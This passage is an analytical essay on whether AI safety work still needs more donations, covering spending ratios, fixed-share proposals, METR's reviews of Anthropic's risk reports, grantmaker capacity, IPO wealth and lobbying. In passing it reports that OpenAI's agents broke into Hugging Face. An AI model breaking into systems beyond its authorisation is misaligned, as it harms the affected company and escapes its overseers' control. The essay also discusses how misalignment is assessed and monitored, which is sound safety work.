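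Some safety research is expensive, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws partly on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", and experiments that involve training cost more than tests of finished models. Automation may raise costs further. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's filing to go public, describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. If computing power can supply research labour, safety researchers will be able to use far more money than they could when they mainly needed salaries.

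Some work advances both safety and capabilities, which also complicates the comparison. All three formulas in the table depend only on the ratio of S to C, so a safety dollar does net harm if it draws in more than C/S dollars of capabilities spending. With S at $1.6 billion and C at $160 billion, that threshold is $100. Most safety research surely draws in less than that, but training on human ratings may be an exception because of its large commercial value. By the same arithmetic, a dollar spent on campaigns to slow AI down does more good than a dollar spent on safety research only if it prevents more than $100 of capabilities spending.

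Some people at AI companies argue that capabilities spending itself serves safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on computing power to accelerate AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively at the frontier, and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse.

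Critics can reply that every company has a reason to believe this about itself, and that a leading competitor also pushes its rivals to go faster. But people who object to further donations can use Amodei's argument. If 1% of the two companies' $160 billion does as much for safety as the same amount spent on specialist work, that adds $1.6 billion, which is nearly equal to the narrow count.

### Proposals for a fixed share

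Several groups of scientists have proposed a minimum share of AI research spending for safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper, which circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* the following May, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Scientists from China and Western countries, who met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

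No leading company adopted the target in the two years that followed. OpenAI had made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share.

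A fixed share would also be hard to enforce, because a company could meet much of a one-third target by relabelling product work as safety work, without starting any new projects on loss of control.

If companies met the target with useful research, additional donations would do much less good. If half of the $160 billion is research spending, a third of that is about $27 billion a year, 16 times the narrow count of safety spending. Under logarithmic returns, the next donated dollar would then do about 6% as much good as it does now. But a fixed share is a claim about absolute priority, in Cotton-Barratt's terms, so someone can support it and still think that a donor's next dollar should go elsewhere.

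### Whether safety work is keeping pace

One can also ask whether safety work is good enough for the systems that companies are building, instead of comparing budgets. In its report covering February to July 2026, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions is low. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The post adds that Anthropic is less sure than before about the risk from automated AI research, because models now score near the top of its best tests.

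METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the argument about misalignment. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

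This is good evidence that safety work at one leading company is not keeping pace with capabilities. If risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reason gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also supports this. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

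The October review describes itself as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Because the review covers only one company, it provides little evidence about the others, which may be doing better or worse.

Inadequate safety work also doesn't prove that another donation would achieve much, because that depends on why the work is inadequate. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a shortage of money can't explain weaknesses in its testing or monitoring. The cause might be a lack of good ideas, too few experienced people, competitive pressure to release models quickly, or the difficulty of the problem. More money helps with some of these much more than others.

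Some evidence suggests that cheap improvements remain. The blog post on Anthropic's report says that the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Mistakes like that suggest more checking would be worthwhile, but Anthropic is in the best position to do it and can easily afford it. Donors can pay for outside reviewers, who have less reason to overlook a company's faults, but those reviewers still need the company's cooperation. METR's November team saw extensive non-public data only because Anthropic agreed to share it.

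## What an extra donation does now

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, said that its impact was now limited mainly by staff time rather than money, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. It expected each AI grantmaker it hired that year to grant more than $30 million in their first twelve months. It thought that if it hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

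Coefficient's technical safety team had already found that more staff meant more good grants. The team tripled its headcount in 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, yet a Coefficient staff member judged that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and the team's budget were the only money that mattered, that growth would have cut the value of the next dollar by about 70%. Presumably the team had a backlog of good proposals that it had lacked the staff to review. But the judgment about impact is an insider's opinion of the team's own grants, and clearing a backlog is a one-time gain.

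Some donations are still useful despite the shortage of grantmakers. Another $1 million in Coefficient's account might go unspent for a year, while the same sum sent directly to a research group could pay salaries next month. By choosing the group, the donor also supplies the scarce judgement about where the money should go.

Some people doubt that money is plentiful, because they can name several respected evaluation and training groups that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's staff reply that some of these groups want money from other sources, some are waiting in Coefficient's queue, and some would spend it on work that is useful but below Coefficient's standard. When donors fund that last kind of work, their money goes to lower-value projects, as the objection implies.

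### Wealth that has not arrived yet

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's stock market launch price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has separately pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). At the launch valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is about $75 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

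Much of this money will arrive late, and much will go to other causes. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Pollard also quotes a historian of philanthropy who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

One rough estimate from mid-2026 was that about 7% of Anthropic's stock would eventually go to good AI safety work. It assumed that the founders held 10% of the company and would spend 17% of their stake on such work, and that staff held 24% and would spend 14% of theirs. It also assumed that outside investors held the other 66%, and that safety philanthropists owned 5% of that portion and would spend 70% of their holdings on good safety work. These are quick guesses, but at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 7% is $105 billion, or more than 60 years of safety philanthropy at the 2026 rate.

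Expected future spending also lowers the value of a dollar given today, so a donor who did not foresee these pledges should already reduce their estimate of that value. The exception is a dollar that buys something later money can't. Coefficient Giving argues that such cases are common because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more to them than money in two years.

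If safety spending rises from $1.6 billion a year to $10 billion by 2028 and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given then would do 16% as much good as a dollar given now. A donor who waited would need investments to grow more than sixfold to do as much good. The expected increase in spending is therefore a reason for people who have already chosen AI safety to give soon, but not a reason to choose AI safety over malaria.

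### Grants the main funder can't make

Outside donors may do more good per dollar than the big funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, its main source of money. Good Ventures declines some promising grants, for example to certain conservative policy groups. A group that lobbies European governments benefits from having identifiably European donors. Many organisations also want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more.

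That implicit match adds less than it appears to, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar elsewhere. If an organisation is three times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the donor's dollar adds 3 units of good and the matching dollar adds another 3, but Good Ventures gives up a grant that would have added 1, so the net gain is 5. If the organisation is only as cost-effective as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing.

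In early 2025, 80,000 Hours found something similar in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. It guessed that many organisations in categories Good Ventures avoids had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic capital. It also estimated that these organisations had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

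Both figures predate the growth of 2026, and both compare one safety grant with another. If returns are logarithmic, that growth has cut the value of the marginal dollar to 39% of its 2025 level. If the multiple of 2 to 5 also still holds, a dollar given to a well-chosen outside grant now does 0.8 to 2 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar did in 2025, so careful donors may have avoided most of the decline.

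Another of Coefficient's arguments has become outdated faster. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The main safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and the 2023 climate figure is only about five to eight times that.

The supply of good projects has grown too, which the simplest version of the objection leaves out. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, then seeing plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what the fund could support. Having more good projects to fund raises the value of the next dollar at any level of spending.

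### A price for the next dollar

The mid-2026 estimate that gave AI safety 7% of Anthropic's stock also included an attempt to value further donations. It started from philanthropic spending of $1.5 billion a year, growing 1.6-fold annually, and calculated how much donors would need to set aside today to fund that spending until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If invested money doubles every year, the amount needed today for each year's spending is 80% of the amount for the year before, because 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8. Adding up these amounts gives about $7 billion.

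The author called this figure unstable, because the assumed growth in spending (1.6-fold a year) is close to the assumed growth in investments (2-fold). If investments grew 1.7-fold a year, the answer would be about $25 billion. If they grew at a more ordinary 20% a year, the series would never converge, but five years of spending would still cost only about $14 billion in today's money. The broad conclusion that the nonprofits need a small part of the available $100 billion holds in each case.

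Even so, the author thought marginal donations were excellent, because the field was spending too little of what it had. They estimated that another $1 billion would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points, or about 1.5 in a million per $1 million. They did not explain how they derived this, and warned that many of their claims were uncertain and unjustified. Most of the $100 billion would instead buy computing power to run AI systems on safety research once those systems can do it well. That spending might reduce the risk by about 0.4 in a million per $1 million, but the author was unsure whether anyone could turn money into useful computing power at that point.

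Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropists, thinks a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth as much as $50 billion of marginal donations. These nonprofits spend perhaps $1.6 billion a year, so the average dollar would be about 30 times as valuable as the next one, which suggests a steep decline in returns. But part of that gap must come from people whose work is worth far more than their salaries. He values a year of one strong researcher's work at $10 million in marginal donations, which makes the case for changing careers much stronger than the case for giving.

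### When donations replace company spending

A donation achieves little if a company would have paid for the same work. Companies gain commercially from some safety research, since it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, a company funds such work until the next dollar would earn as much in capabilities. If it reaches that point at $100 million and donors then supply $20 million of equivalent research for free, the company's best response is to cut its own spending to $80 million. The total amount of safety research stays the same, and the company has $20 million more for capabilities.

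Donations are completely crowded out only if the donated work is a perfect substitute for the company's own. If each donated dollar displaces 30 cents of company spending, it still adds 70 cents. A company can't expect the public to trust its own audit as much as an outside one. Researchers worried about catastrophe may also find problems that a product team would fix only superficially. And even if the company would have done the work a year later, having it sooner is very valuable when the deadline is close.

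Most importantly, the model applies only where companies profit from safety work. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the commercial incentives for firms to invest in it as comparatively weak. A donor can't displace spending that a company wouldn't have made anyway. Donations for research on verifying international treaties are therefore less likely to displace company spending than donations for training models to refuse harmful requests.

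Those incentives have probably strengthened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this raise awareness of the risk, which prompts more safety work. That work makes further incidents rarer, and attention then fades. Donated work that prevents only small, visible failures may therefore weaken the pressure for more safety work. This feedback is plausible, but nobody has measured it or how much other funding a donated dollar displaces.

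A company can also respond to safety work by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* models a lab that chooses how far to push its systems and pushes further when safety work makes each step less dangerous. Depending on the assumptions, the lab's choice cancels some or all of the benefit, or even makes survival less likely than before. Drivers may similarly brake later when their cars have better brakes. If such offsets are large, each dollar for technical safety, whether already spent or newly donated, does less good than a count of spending suggests.

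### Lobbying and advocacy

Many defenders accept that research is well funded but argue that political work is underfunded. The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group organised as a 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Most safety money goes to 501(c)(3) charities, which offer the deduction but can do only limited lobbying.

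The true ratio is smaller than 300 to 1, because that figure compares a whole industry with a single group. The ratio can also change quickly. Anthropic alone has since given the advocacy group Public First Action $20 million, about 65 times what the largest safety group had spent on lobbying.

An early count, made by searching for the word "policy", found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2025. The search missed at least five others of over $1 million each. Those five seem to have gone to 501(c)(3) organisations, so the claim that little money goes to lobbying is better supported than the claim that little goes to policy work in general. Advocates also point out that tax status is a poor guide to need, because several 501(c)(3) groups that campaign for a pause in AI development are short of money too.

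A donor who gives to a 501(c)(4) instead of a 501(c)(3) gives up the tax deduction. Under US rules in force since 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can't deduct the first 0.5% of income given, or $25,000. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. A 501(c)(4) donation of $658,750 does more good only if each dollar is at least 1.52 times as effective. State taxes raise that threshold, and giving shares also changes the calculation. For a donor whose total giving is below the 0.5% floor, the two kinds of gift cost the same.

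Big funders can't easily close this gap. Private foundations may not contribute to political campaigns, and they face extra rules when they give to a 501(c)(4). The law also caps an individual's gifts to a candidate at $7,000, so a thousand small donors can together give a candidate more than one billionaire can. The industry may respond by raising its lobbying budget, but that at least costs it money. A donor who believes that political work is effective has good reason to think the next dollar does more good there than in research.

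### Who pays for scrutiny

The source of funding matters most for groups that check on AI companies. OpenAI, for example, brought in Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan notes that Redwood depends on a Coefficient grant, and that the next wave of such grants depends on the stock market value of OpenAI and Anthropic. A crash in AI shares would then shrink the budgets for independent scrutiny, perhaps just as companies cut their own safety teams.

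Conflicts of interest are a separate worry. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient, were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. Employees who become rich through Anthropic may sincerely favour the technical research it already does over campaigns to slow the company down.

New donors won't necessarily bring new opinions about what to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient invites people who want to give over $250,000 a year to use its ready-made funds, which would suit a busy engineer. Even when funding is plentiful overall, little of it comes from people who have no stake in AI and choose grants independently.

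### Other dangers from AI

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, would move resources to problems adjacent to AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) lists the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space, among others. He thinks an additional person is generally more valuable in these areas than in technical safety or safety governance. Technical researchers already have training programmes and company jobs that can start at around $1 million a year, while the newer areas have almost no pipeline for training and recruiting people.

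MacAskill concedes that these areas can absorb far fewer people now, and compares them to work on AI takeover around 2014. For donors, this means making small grants to start organisations and find out what is worth doing, rather than giving hundreds of millions at once. He also says the case will seem weak to anyone who thinks takeover is very likely.

A survey of people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, found similar preferences. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers in February, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%. When rating where the field should direct its effort, from −2 (less) to +2 (more), they gave an average of +0.78 to the risk of people seizing power with AI and −0.14 to takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% put technical safety research among the areas most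 in need of significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy came near the top.

People can think the danger is enormous and still believe that the best-known response to it has enough money. But the meeting's organisers invited people who largely shared an outlook, and memos circulated beforehand emphasised the risk of human power grabs. The question was also ambiguous, since some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. The overall preference for other work over work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032.

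### Other causes altogether

Few people openly draw the objection's full conclusion, that donors should leave AI safety for another cause. *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* comes close. It argues that far more of the new AI wealth should go to animals, but because of the amount of animal suffering rather than a surplus of safety money. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes the same wealth will go toward fighting extreme poverty. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026.

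The mid-2026 estimate allows a crude comparison with malaria charities. If $1 million cuts the chance of takeover by 1.5 in a million, and a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, the donation saves 6,000 lives on average, at about $170 each. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Counting only people alive today, the estimate would have to be more than about 30 times too optimistic for malaria charities to save more lives per dollar.

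An error of that size is easy to make. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimated that an early-career researcher's work was worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities, using what seemed to be sceptical assumptions. One of them was a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%, or 33 times as high. The mistake made safety work look worse than it should have, and the author now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.
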